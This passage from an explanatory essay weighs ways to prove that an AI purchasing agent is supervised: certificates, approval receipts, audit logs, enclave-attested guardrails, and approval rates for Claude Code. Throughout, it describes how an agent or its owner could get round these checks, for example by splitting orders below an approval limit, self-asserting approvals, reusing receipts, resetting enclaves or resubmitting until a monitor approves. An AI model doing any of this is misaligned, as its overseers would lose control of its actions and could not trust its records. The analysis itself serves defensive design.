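where r is the number of points lost per hour. At Sharif's typical rate of two points an hour, the perfect newcomer would be down to 79 after half an hour and could no longer buy anything.

Relying parties report how the agent behaves. A successful operation adds between half a point and two points, and a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25. To prevent manipulation, Sharif recommends accepting at most ten reports an hour about an agent from any one relying party. Even at half a point each, ten successful orders an hour add five points, more than the score loses in an hour at the typical rate. If O stopped watching the purchasing agent, its score could keep rising as long as its orders looked normal.

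The score may still be useful. Sharif compares it to a credit score, and it resembles the record of disputed orders that a large supplier could keep, except that many suppliers contribute to it. But supervision matters most for the rare disastrous order, and a long run of ordinary orders is little evidence of whether anybody would stop a disastrous one.

APKI can also set spending limits, per transaction and per period. Suppose the buyer's agent may spend $20,000 a day and splits a $48,000 purchase into five orders of $9,600. If one payment processor handles all five, it can refuse the third, which would bring the day's total to $28,800.

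Organisations new to each other would have trouble using the system, because a relying party must reject an agent unless it has already set up an agreement with the agent's organisation and obtained that organisation's keys. Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure has a similar requirement. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes the more common situation, in which an agent from organisation A contacts organisation B, and B must judge a permission issued under A's keys, usually without any agreement between the two.

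Some companies already issue certificates to AI agents without waiting for a standard. Sharif quotes a March 2026 survey by HID Global, a vendor of digital certificates, in which 16% of enterprises did so. The figure doesn't show what those certificates are meant to prove. Many probably just let a company's own systems recognise its own agents, which is much easier than convincing a supplier to trust them.

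### Approval receipts

An approval receipt covers a single action, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do later. In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) notes that eleven proposed formats for recording agents' actions leave a space for human approval without defining what belongs in it. The draft fills that space with either a signed approval or the hash of one stored elsewhere. The hash keeps the approver's name out of the record until a relying party needs it.

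Schrock sets five rules for whoever checks the approval:

1. Only a receipt counts as evidence. The checker must verify the signatures in it or compare its hash with the one in the record. A field that merely asserts that a human approved is worth nothing.
2. The receipt must be for the same action as the record. A genuine approval for 400 valves can't support an order for 400 pumps.
3. A valid signature is not enough. The checker must also have the issuer's key from an independent source, and must report separately whether the signature is valid and whether it accepts the issuer.
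4. A missing receipt means that there is no evidence of approval. If the checker's policy requires approval, it has to refuse.
5. If a record contains both an approval and a hash, the two must match. Otherwise neither counts.

The first rule addresses the easiest way to cheat. An agent that fills in its own records can easily write "approved: yes" whether or not anyone approved the action, and a supplier's software might accept it. The fourth rule prevents the kind of failure that made browsers' revocation checks so weak, in which browsers treated a missing reply as confirmation that a certificate had not been revoked.

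Schrock also distinguishes a refusal from a missing receipt. If a manager rejects an order, her signed refusal is evidence that an auditor can use later. A missing receipt alone doesn't prove that nobody approved the order, because the receipt may be in a system the auditor didn't search. The auditor can only sign a statement that he looked in certain places at a certain time and found no receipt.

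For very large orders, a policy can require approval by two people. Under the draft, the approvals must come from different people, so one manager with two keys could not meet the requirement alone. Schrock leaves the matching of keys to people to the rules for the receipts. His company, EMILIA Protocol, has its own receipt format, which is the draft's main example.

### What the approver saw

A signed receipt could still mislead if the manager saw one order on her screen and signed another. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, tries to prevent this by including the displayed text in the signature. For the valves, the approver's phone would show something like this:

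```
purchase
amount_usd: 48000
item: valve V-20
quantity: 400
supplier: Northfield Valves
```

When she approves, the phone hashes both this text and a machine-readable version of the order, then signs the two hashes with a key that never leaves its security chip. The signed token also contains an expiry time and a number that makes it usable only once. Before shipping, the supplier recomputes both hashes from the order it is about to fill. If the agent has changed 400 to 4,000 since she approved, the hashes won't match the signed ones and the supplier must refuse the order.

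The supplier also needs to know whose phone it is. Each phone must register once with an enrolment service, which confirms that the phone's key is in secure hardware. The supplier accepts only registered keys.

Thallapelly concedes that the signature cannot prove that a human read the text, that the text was legible, or that the phone's operating system displayed it accurately. The phone also reports whether it detects tampering with its software, but a thoroughly compromised phone could falsely report none.

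The format also has limits for purchasing. The text lists only the details of the order, so the manager wouldn't see that the company already has 3,000 valves in its warehouse. Each supplier also keeps its own list of used tokens. If the approved text doesn't name the supplier and nothing else ties the token to one order, an agent could show the same approval to two suppliers, and neither would find the token on its list. Thallapelly leaves coordination between suppliers to other systems. Including the supplier's name, as in the example, is a simple precaution.

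### Certifying the order instead of the agent

Approval receipts point towards a more radical design, in which institutions would attest to the conditions of each action and nobody would certify the agent. For the valves, the buyer's bank could sign a statement that it has reserved $48,000, the finance department could sign a confirmation that the order fits the budget, and the manager could sign her approval. The supplier would ship if all three signatures were valid, regardless of which program sent the order.

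This arrangement has advantages because each institution vouches only for something it controls, at the moment when it matters. No certificate has to stay true for months while the buyer changes the agent's model or instructions, and the supplier no longer has to work out which copy of the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues make the related point that a customer can test a software agent's code without knowing how reliable the agent is in general.

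Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives another argument for this design, though she doesn't propose it. She writes that knowing which software is making a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent has authority without learning who granted it. She also worries about privacy, because an agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to achieve and under what constraints, such as finding a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. A permanent identifier would let different services piece this together.

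But checking each action separately can miss some harm. Five orders for $9,600 could each be funded and within budget, but together evade the approval rule. An agent negotiating with suppliers might reveal the buyer's highest price in conversation without placing an order that somebody could check. An overseer who reads everything the agent does might notice both.

How much this matters depends on the relying party. Once the bank has guaranteed payment, the supplier loses little if the buyer didn't need the valves. A company that lets a stranger's agent into its customer database can't protect itself with a bank guarantee, so it has a much stronger reason to ask who is supervising the agent.

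### Audit records and the AUDIT session

Certificates and receipts do not show what an agent did. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and every outside service keep separate records. Each request carries a shared identifier, so an auditor can later connect, for example, a manager's instruction with the agent's decision and the supplier's shipment.

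An agent's own records may help its owner, but they can't settle a dispute with an outsider, who has no reason to believe them. Under the draft, an auditing service separate from the agent would therefore collect and sign records. The supplier would record the order as it arrived, whatever the agent later reported.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz combine two kinds of protection, and a deployment can use either or both. Attestation, preferably with evidence signed by hardware, documents which program produced a record and in what configuration, which helps to show that the record is authentic. An append-only log shows that the record existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. A record can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the buyer invented an approval and logged it promptly, the log would still show that the record was unaltered.

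Shared records could also expose the five split orders if all five suppliers gave their records to the same auditor and the agent attached the same identifier to each order. The draft requires the agent to pass on the identifier unchanged. An agent trying to hide the split could start each order as if it were a new task, and the auditor would then have to connect the orders by the buyer's name and the dates.

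In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session at the IETF, and the request was marked as declined on 6 July. On the second attempt, AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a subject deserves a working group. The IETF's agenda allotted ten minutes to the architecture and thirty to open discussion of what a group should cover, and it ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Even a successful session would only begin the work on a standard.

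The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similarly early stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how companies might identify agents, how agents differ from other software, and which existing standards might apply. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST regards the established technologies X.509, OAuth and SPIFFE as a starting point that will need to evolve. OAuth lets one program act for a user within limits, and SPIFFE names programs inside an organisation.

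On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in a NIST series, set out principles for such systems. The series covers identity (who the agent is), authentication (how it proves this) and authorisation (what it may do). An agent can meet all three requirements without anyone supervising it.

### The five drafts compared

| | X.509 profile | APKI | Approval binding | OASNT | Audit architecture |
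|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Any certificate authority | The agent owner's own authority | The approver, under an issuer the supplier accepts | The approver's phone | Each party, plus an auditing service |
| Exact claim | This company owns the agent and gave it these permissions | The same, plus a trust score | A named person approved this action | This phone's key signed this text and this action | This party recorded these events |
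| Evidence checked | Platform, domain, ideally the company | Whatever the authority's policy requires, plus reports of past behaviour | Signatures and hashes | Phone hardware at enrolment, then signature and hashes | Signatures, optionally hardware evidence |
| Lifetime | Up to 365 days | 5 minutes to 24 hours | Set by the receipt's own format | One use, with a short expiry | Permanent record |
| Withdrawal | Status check, kill switch | Expiry, status check, revocation list, falling score | Signed record that the approval was revoked | Expiry | None, since the record describes the past |
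| Public log | Recommended | Required | Optional | Not part of the token | Optional |

None of the five proposals includes an attestation that an overseer is watching the agent. The X.509 profile comes closest to attesting that O can stop the agent, but it provides only an address to which O might be able to send a request.

APKI best reflects the lessons of the web's mistakes, with its short certificate lifetimes and compulsory logs. But its evidence can be weak, because an authority may accept an agent's own description of its abilities as long as the certificate marks the description as self-declared. Higher grades are for tests by the authority, checks by an independent auditor, and limits enforced by hardware. A format for attesting supervision could usefully copy these labels. A supplier who read "O watches (self-declared)" would at least know that nobody else had checked the claim.

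### Who could sign for supervision

All these formats can include a statement about O if somebody is willing to sign it. The possible signers differ in what they can observe and in who pays them.

| Issuer | What it can see | What it may miss | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | The model, and the agent's requests if it hosts the model | What happens inside the buyer's company | The buyer, through usage fees |
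| Deployer (the buyer) | Its own staff, software and records | Faults it hasn't looked for | Nobody, but it wants the order accepted |
| Commercial certificate authority | Domains, company registers, documents | The agent at work | The buyer, per certificate |
| Monitoring vendor (such as O) | Every action that the buyer sends to it | Copies of the agent that bypass it | The buyer, by subscription |
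| Auditor | Records, staff and drills during a visit | The rest of the year | The buyer |
| State | Whatever the law lets it inspect | Agents in other countries | Taxpayers or licence fees |

The buyer is one of the six and pays four of the others. Websites likewise paid TRUSTe and the certificate authorities that vouched for them. The supplier could pay for the statement instead, but O's contract is with the buyer, who decides what O may tell others.

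O has the best view of daily supervision, so its incentives matter most. Suppose it earns $6,000 a year from a buyer that has stopped sending it the agent's actions. If O refuses to sign, it probably loses the customer. If it signs anyway, there is a 2% chance that somebody finds out and O has to pay damages of D. Lying is the worse bet only if

0.02 × D > $6,000,

so D has to exceed $300,000. A small monitoring company might not have that much money. The rules for Extended Validation certificates required authorities to have $5 million of insurance, and a network that accepts attestations could demand something similar from O. More frequent drills would also help. If they raised the chance of discovery to 20%, damages of $30,000 would be enough.

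A commercial authority would be cheap and could start quickly, since it already has the software and is on lists that others accept, but it would know about O only from documents. Developers can see more, at least when they host the model themselves. They could confirm that an agent's requests passed through a monitoring program, but not whether a person at the buyer's office read the alerts. Chan and colleagues observe that certifying the companies behind agents may not help much if many users modify and run their own agents. A developer that publishes its model for download can't see those agents.

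A state that issued certificates would have no customers to lose, but it may not be ready to issue them. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital identities for AI agents and acknowledged that the government had no unified system for establishing them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The government is therefore unlikely to certify the supervision of other people's agents soon.

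The most honest arrangement is probably for each party to sign only what it has seen. The authority would vouch for the company's name, O for the time of the last action it received, and the auditor for the result of a drill on a particular day. The supplier would have more signatures to check, but its software can do that in milliseconds, and the supplier would know whom to blame if a statement turned out to be false.

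### An order for 400 valves

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy those 400 valves for $48,000 from a supplier that has never heard of the buyer. Company policy requires a person to approve any purchase above $10,000, and O is supposed to be watching. O's software crashed last week, and no one has noticed.

Under Sharif's X.509 profile, the agent presents a one-year certificate with level 3 and the capability "purchase". The supplier's software verifies the chain of signatures and the dates, then checks the certificate's status with the authority. The status is "good" because nobody has reported anything. Level 3 is high enough for a purchase and the capability matches, so the supplier ships the valves, although no manager has seen the order. The supplier has learned which company owns the agent, which would help it recover an unpaid invoice, but nothing about O.

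A level 4 certificate shows that an agent may make large payments if a person approves them, but the checks in the profile don't include asking for the approval. A cautious supplier might demand level 4 for orders above $10,000 because that level requires human approval. The supplier would then be requiring agents with more authority, without getting any more evidence that anyone had used that authority properly.

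Now suppose the supplier requires an approval receipt that includes the displayed text, following Schrock and Thallapelly. The agent sends the order to the purchasing manager's phone. She taps "approve", whether or not she has read the order, and the phone signs the receipt. If the agent alters the quantity, reuses last month's receipt or claims without a receipt that she agreed, the supplier's software refuses the order. O's crash doesn't affect this check, because the receipt doesn't depend on O.

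The supplier still has to know that the key belongs to the buyer's purchasing manager. Under Schrock's third rule, it must refuse a receipt from an issuer whose key it hasn't obtained independently, and it has no keys from a company it has never dealt with. So a new buyer's first order fails even if the manager did approve it.

Combining the two could solve this. The certificate establishes that the agent belongs to the company that controls a certain domain. The company could publish its approvers' keys at that domain, where the supplier's software could fetch them separately from the order. Schrock recommends a similar pairing for irreversible actions, with one credential to identify the program and another to show which person authorised what it is about to do. The buyer would be vouching for its own manager, but companies already do this whenever an employee signs a purchase order.

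The supplier would then know that someone the buyer had put in charge of purchasing approved these 400 valves at this price, but it still would not know that O has been down for a week. If the agent had placed five orders of $9,600 with five suppliers, none of them would have asked for a receipt.

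## 2025 to 2026: hardware evidence that a guardrail ran

O's software had been down for a week when the supplier shipped the valves, and neither a certificate nor an approval receipt would have shown the outage. If O is a program, the supplier could ask for evidence from the computer that runs it. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which hardware signs a statement that a particular guardrail processed a particular response. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break a rule.

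### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. This requires an enclave, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from everything else. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the operating system can't read it. Companies often use enclaves to hide their data from the cloud provider whose machines they rent (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The supplier instead wants proof that the buyer hasn't changed the checking program.

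Suppose the buyer's checking program, f, rejects any order above $10,000 that lacks a manager's approval receipt. For the 400 valves, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The buyer starts an enclave with f in it. The hardware hashes the program and keeps the result, called the measurement m.
2. The buyer loads its purchasing agent into the enclave. It does this after the measurement, so the agent can stay secret.
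3. The agent reads the supplier's quotation x and proposes an order r. The program f checks the order and lets it through.
4. f computes d = H(x, r), a hash that commits it to this quotation and this order.
5. The hardware signs m and d with a key that never leaves it. A chain of certificates connects this key to a root key of the chip maker or cloud provider.
6. The supplier checks the chain of signatures, compares m with the measurement it has computed from f's published code, and recomputes d from the quotation and the order.

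If everything matches, the supplier knows that f processed this order, and it doesn't have to take the buyer's word for it or see the agent. A random number in each quotation would stop the buyer from reusing an old attestation.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the enclave technology, an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and the hardware vendor's attestation service. The supplier may control the list, but not the other two.

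### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in an enclave on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A wrapper program started the guardrail and the agent, and let the agent reach a language model only through the guardrail, which checked inputs, outputs and tool use.

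The tests covered two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki searches the web to check factual claims.

To simulate a dishonest developer, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures catch such changes in any correct implementation, so the result mainly shows that the software had no obvious bugs. The researchers did not attack the hardware or try to fool the guardrail in these trials.

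| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took five thousandths of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run OpenClaw, because the enclave has to hold a whole operating system in memory. Over a year, that comes to about $1,680, compared with $91 for the small machine. The extra cost might deter somebody who runs a free chatbot, but probably not a company that spends $48,000 on valves.

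### A valid proof from a weak guardrail

Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and the enclave would have issued a valid proof for each of the 46% that passed. Of the messages that the guardrail called safe, 13% were unsafe. The published rates imply that a little over a fifth of all the test messages were unsafe, so a message that passed was less likely to be unsafe, but the reduction was much smaller than "verified guardrail" suggests. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

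Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting proof of guardrail execution as proof of safety. They also note that a dishonest developer can study the guardrail, because its code has to be public for users to compute m, and try different wordings on a private copy until one gets through. Their example is a financial news agent that gets past its guardrail this way and then gives misleading advice with a genuine proof attached. They suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that experts consider best practice. Users would then have to trust whoever decides which guardrails qualify.

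Another weakness is that the developer's agent runs in the same enclave but isn't part of the measurement. If it could execute commands there, it might switch off the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers propose limiting the developer's part to text instructions that can't run as code.

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation shows that the wrapper was programmed to consult the service, but not which model the service used to answer. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the right service by checking its website certificate and pinning its key, but part of the hardware proof then depends on the web PKI.

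The public demonstration, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, offered less than the full design. It supplied an attestation only when the user asked or the agent chose to offer one, and the attestation's hash covered the answer but not the question. In the published example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the agent advises against it. If the agent had answered "yes" to some harmless question, anyone could have presented that attested answer as its reply to the question about the token.

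### Audited models, declared agents and authorised actions

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that attests to a different fact, a model's score on a safety test. The model and the test go into an enclave together, so the model's owner doesn't have to reveal the model and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test questions. The enclave runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a public log. Later, another enclave loads the model for users, confirms that the model's hash matches the log entry, and attaches the score to every answer.

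This solves a problem with ordinary audits, which is that a company could have one model audited and offer customers another. The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares the machine without an enclave to the graphics processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

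The model fit into the enclave only after compression. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. The protocol lets a company audit the compressed version and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version was made from the full one. The user then relies on a score from a slightly different model.

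*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that whoever hosts an agent may interfere with it, and cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for profit. In its system, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a public document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. The host must then prove that every output came from the listed model and tools.

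When the model runs on another company's servers, the host can't put it in an enclave. Instead, the host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's provider, so that neither can complete it alone. Of the two, only the host can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which proves that the answer came from the provider's server. In tests with five models, the first exchange took 16% to 77% longer than a direct one, and the 32nd took two to eight times as long. A demonstration agent that trades cryptocurrency needed 5.8 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for occasional trades.

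VET doesn't stop the host from withholding or delaying answers, or from passing on only the ones it likes. Suppose O's program is a language model that approves a dubious order one time in five. If the buyer submits the order ten times and the results are independent, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one approval. It can then send the supplier that approval, with a genuine proof, and never mention the rejections.

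The third design, in Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, concerns what an agent was authorised to do. It uses software rather than special hardware. A contract states which actions the agent may take and until when. A gateway program allows or refuses each proposed action, a separate program carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder keeps a signed history. The gateway issues a certificate only if

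- a valid contract authorised the run,
- the gateway allowed every action that had an effect,
- refused actions had no effect,
- nobody has altered the history, and
- the saved inputs and settings match the history, so that an auditor can replay the run.

The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. The prototype rejected every altered history and every action that had skipped the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang describe this as confirmation that the mechanism works, not as evidence of security, because the trials did not include stolen keys.

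A supplier's more basic objection would be that the buyer would normally operate the gateway and the recorder, while the security proof assumes that nobody has tampered with either. The certificate is useful to the buyer's auditors, but an outsider would want the two programs to run in an enclave or at an independent company.

| Design | What a valid proof shows | Whom the user has to trust | What can still go wrong |
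|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | This guardrail processed this response | AWS and any outside model service | The guardrail misses something |
| Schnabl and colleagues | The model that answered has this test score | The hardware vendor and whoever chose the test | The model behaves differently outside the test |
| Grigor and colleagues | The output came from the declared model and tools | The notary and the model's provider | The host shows only the outputs it likes |
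| Rhodes and Kang | The recorded actions stayed within the contract | Whoever runs the gateway and recorder | The contract allows something harmful |

A standard format could carry some of these measurements. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire in August, proposes one. Its fields include hashes of the model and of the policy on inputs, the owner's identity, and the addresses the agent may contact. Different parties can sign different layers, so the hardware attests to the enclave, and the enclave, rather than the agent, reports the model's hash. The format has no field for an overseer, and the draft's security considerations section is empty.

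### The chip maker as root authority

With remote attestation, the supplier relies on the company that owns the root key rather than on the buyer. AWS and Huawei Cloud each run their own public key infrastructure for attestations, with their own root certificate. Attestations from AMD's chips lead back to an AMD root key. The supplier has to decide which of these roots to accept, and a forger needs to defeat only the weakest accepted root, as the break-ins of 2011 showed for websites.

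A chip maker is in some ways a better issuer than O. It has nothing to gain from a particular order for valves, and it doesn't lose a customer by reporting that the buyer ran the wrong program. But it would be very hard for suppliers to stop trusting a chip maker. Browser makers took three years to stop trusting Symantec, and a supplier that stopped accepting Intel's or AMD's root key would turn away every buyer whose enclaves run on those chips.

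Hardware keys can leak, so verifiers need a way to reject those that have. AMD publishes lists of revoked certificates. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a software vendor's guide, explains how to use a stored copy on a machine without internet access. That copy could be out of date. AWS's enclave certificates expire after three hours, according to AWS News (2023). For a related product, AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* tells verifiers to turn off revocation list checks.

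In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the keys could also be used to defeat attestation on Nvidia's graphics processors. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that f is running in an enclave while running something else on an unprotected computer. The signature would be genuine, so the supplier's checks would all pass.

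AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its product isn't designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel likewise kept its existing position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies have responded differently in other cases. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, describing them in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra precaution. When a researcher claimed in 2024 to have extracted one of Intel's root keys, Intel (2024) answered that the tested machines lacked its latest protections.

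The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but much less for an attestation of supervision, because the buyer is the party with a motive to forge it. A buyer that owns the server can take as long as it likes to dismantle the machine.

The supplier should therefore accept attestations only from machines that the buyer can't touch, such as those of a large cloud provider. The supplier would have to trust the provider's confirmation that the chip is in its building. It would also have to trust the provider not to forge attestations, since Tom's Hardware has reported on research in which a malicious cloud host could forge them from AMD chips.

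Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on several vendors' hardware. Suppose each of two vendors has a 5% chance of a serious break in a given year, independently of the other. If the supplier demands attestations from both, a forger has to break both, and the chance that both break in the same year is only 0.25%. But the buyer's secrets are now in two places, and the chance that at least one leaks rises to almost 10%.

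### Orders that never reach the enclave

A valid proof for the valves shows that f checked that order, but not that f checked every order the agent placed. The agent, or a second copy of it, could buy from other suppliers over an ordinary internet connection, and no enclave would record those purchases. The claim "O watches the agent" could then be false even though every attestation the valve supplier had received was true.

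This is the problem of completeness. (Grigor and colleagues use the word differently, to mean that the verifier always accepts an honest run.) The supplier may not mind, since its own order was checked, but it has more reason to worry if unchecked orders could empty the buyer's account before the supplier's invoice is due.

Rhodes and Kang put the problem into their mathematics. If the gateway and recorder are sound, the chance that an attacker obtains a valid certificate for a run that broke the rules is at most

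δ + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here δ is the chance of forging a signature or defeating a hash, which is negligible. The last two terms cover undeclared inputs and faulty timestamps. The most important term is ε_tc, the chance that an action was not recorded, and no cryptography can reduce it. If one company in fifty has forgotten an old password that lets its agent pay without going through the gateway, ε_tc is 2%.

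Their remedy is to give only the checked path the credentials needed to act. They prove that every lasting change will have a record if

1. only one program, the one behind the gateway, has credentials that can make such changes;
2. that program must record each change, and receive the recorder's signed acknowledgement, before making it; and
3. nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Cloud providers already sell some of the parts. AWS's key management service accepts attestations from enclaves, as its *Cryptographic attestation* describes. Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* explains that a customer can restrict a key to enclaves with an approved measurement. The buyer could protect its payment key this way. If an engineer removed the approval rule from f, m would change, and the service would not unlock the key.

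*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a vault holds the passwords and the agent gets only a reference to them. The vault can make the outside call itself, so an attacker who takes over the agent finds no password to steal. The attacker can still ask the vault to do anything the agent is allowed to do.

The supplier can't inspect the buyer's credentials, though. An administrator could change the rule on the payment key, and an employee could give the agent a company credit card. The buyer's bank could provide better evidence. The enclave would generate a new key pair and attest to the public key, and the bank would confirm that it pays from this account only on orders signed with the matching private key. The bank can confirm this because it controls the account, but it can't vouch for accounts at other banks.

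Many companies also buy parts on credit and pay the invoice a month later, so placing an order requires no payment key, only a supplier willing to ship. The remedy then works only with suppliers that require the enclave's signature, and it can be bypassed through any supplier that accepts a plain email.

### The purchasing agent with O in the enclave

Suppose O's monitoring program runs in the enclave as part of f, and every order needs an attestation. If the program crashes, the attestations stop and the supplier refuses the next order. With a certificate issued by an organisation, the supplier would have to wait for somebody to notice the crash and revoke the certificate.

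Outages would again tempt suppliers to fail open. An extra second of delay, by contrast, makes no difference to an order for valves.

How useful the attestation is depends on the check. A program can apply the rule "no order above $10,000 without a valid receipt" exactly, because it only has to compare two numbers and verify a signature. Deciding whether the company needs 400 valves takes judgement, and a language model that makes this decision could be wrong as often as Llama Guard was. A dishonest supplier might also manipulate it by hiding instructions to the agent in a quotation, and as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an enclave will run a hijacked agent just as it would any other.

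To catch five orders of $9,600 by adding them up, f needs a record of the earlier ones. An AWS enclave starts with empty memory and has no permanent storage, so the buyer could restart it after each order, or run five copies that each check only one. All five attestations would be valid. The running total has to be kept somewhere the buyer can't reset it, for example at the bank.

Software updates cause more routine trouble. Every new version of f has a new measurement, and the supplier has to decide whether to accept it. A supplier with 500 buyers who each update once a month would have to make 6,000 decisions a year. Suppliers won't read that much code, so they will probably pay another company for a list of approved measurements. That company would in effect be an issuer, and it could be careless, like CrossCert, or paid by the buyers whose programs it approves.

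The hardware can attest only to what a program does. If O's program sends doubtful orders to an employee, the enclave can show that it sent her the valve order and received her signed approval before releasing the order. Like any approval receipt, this doesn't show that she read it.

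## 2026: how well agents are supervised in practice

The best data on whether people read what they approve come from programmers who work with AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

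A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, and they arrive less often than permission requests, of which there can be hundreds per day.

Many users turn off some or all of the agent's requests for permission. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and these rules are often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled.

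Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports from another Anthropic study that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. People who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session, which would explain part of the difference. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. That could well be better supervision, but it would make an attestation that "a person approves every command" false.

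### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out how many bad requests people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on a programming task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether each action is allowed.

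| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers who use auto mode get more work out of its product. The testers also had little at stake, and a manager about to spend $48,000 on valves would probably check more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the early and late requests came from the same artificial setting. It also fits older experiments, cited in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), in which people accepted an AI system's recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it. Interrupting people helped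 only if it made them think about the decision.

A stricter approval rule could therefore make supervision worse. If a buyer required approval for every order above $500 rather than $10,000, its manager would get far more requests and, like the testers late in a session, might catch fewer of the bad ones, even though the buyer would look more careful.

Adding a person's review to a program's may also help less than it seems to. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six. If each tester had checked everything after the program, the two together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the program alone. An attestation that lists both "O's software checks every order" and "a person approves every order" may therefore suggest more protection than the second check adds. A person who sees only a few doubtful cases a week might do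 much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How much an automated overseer misses

Auto mode's checking program reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic deliberately hides the agent's own explanations from it, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast filter looks at each action first and blocks anything doubtful. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Anthropic published these results for an early version:

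| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
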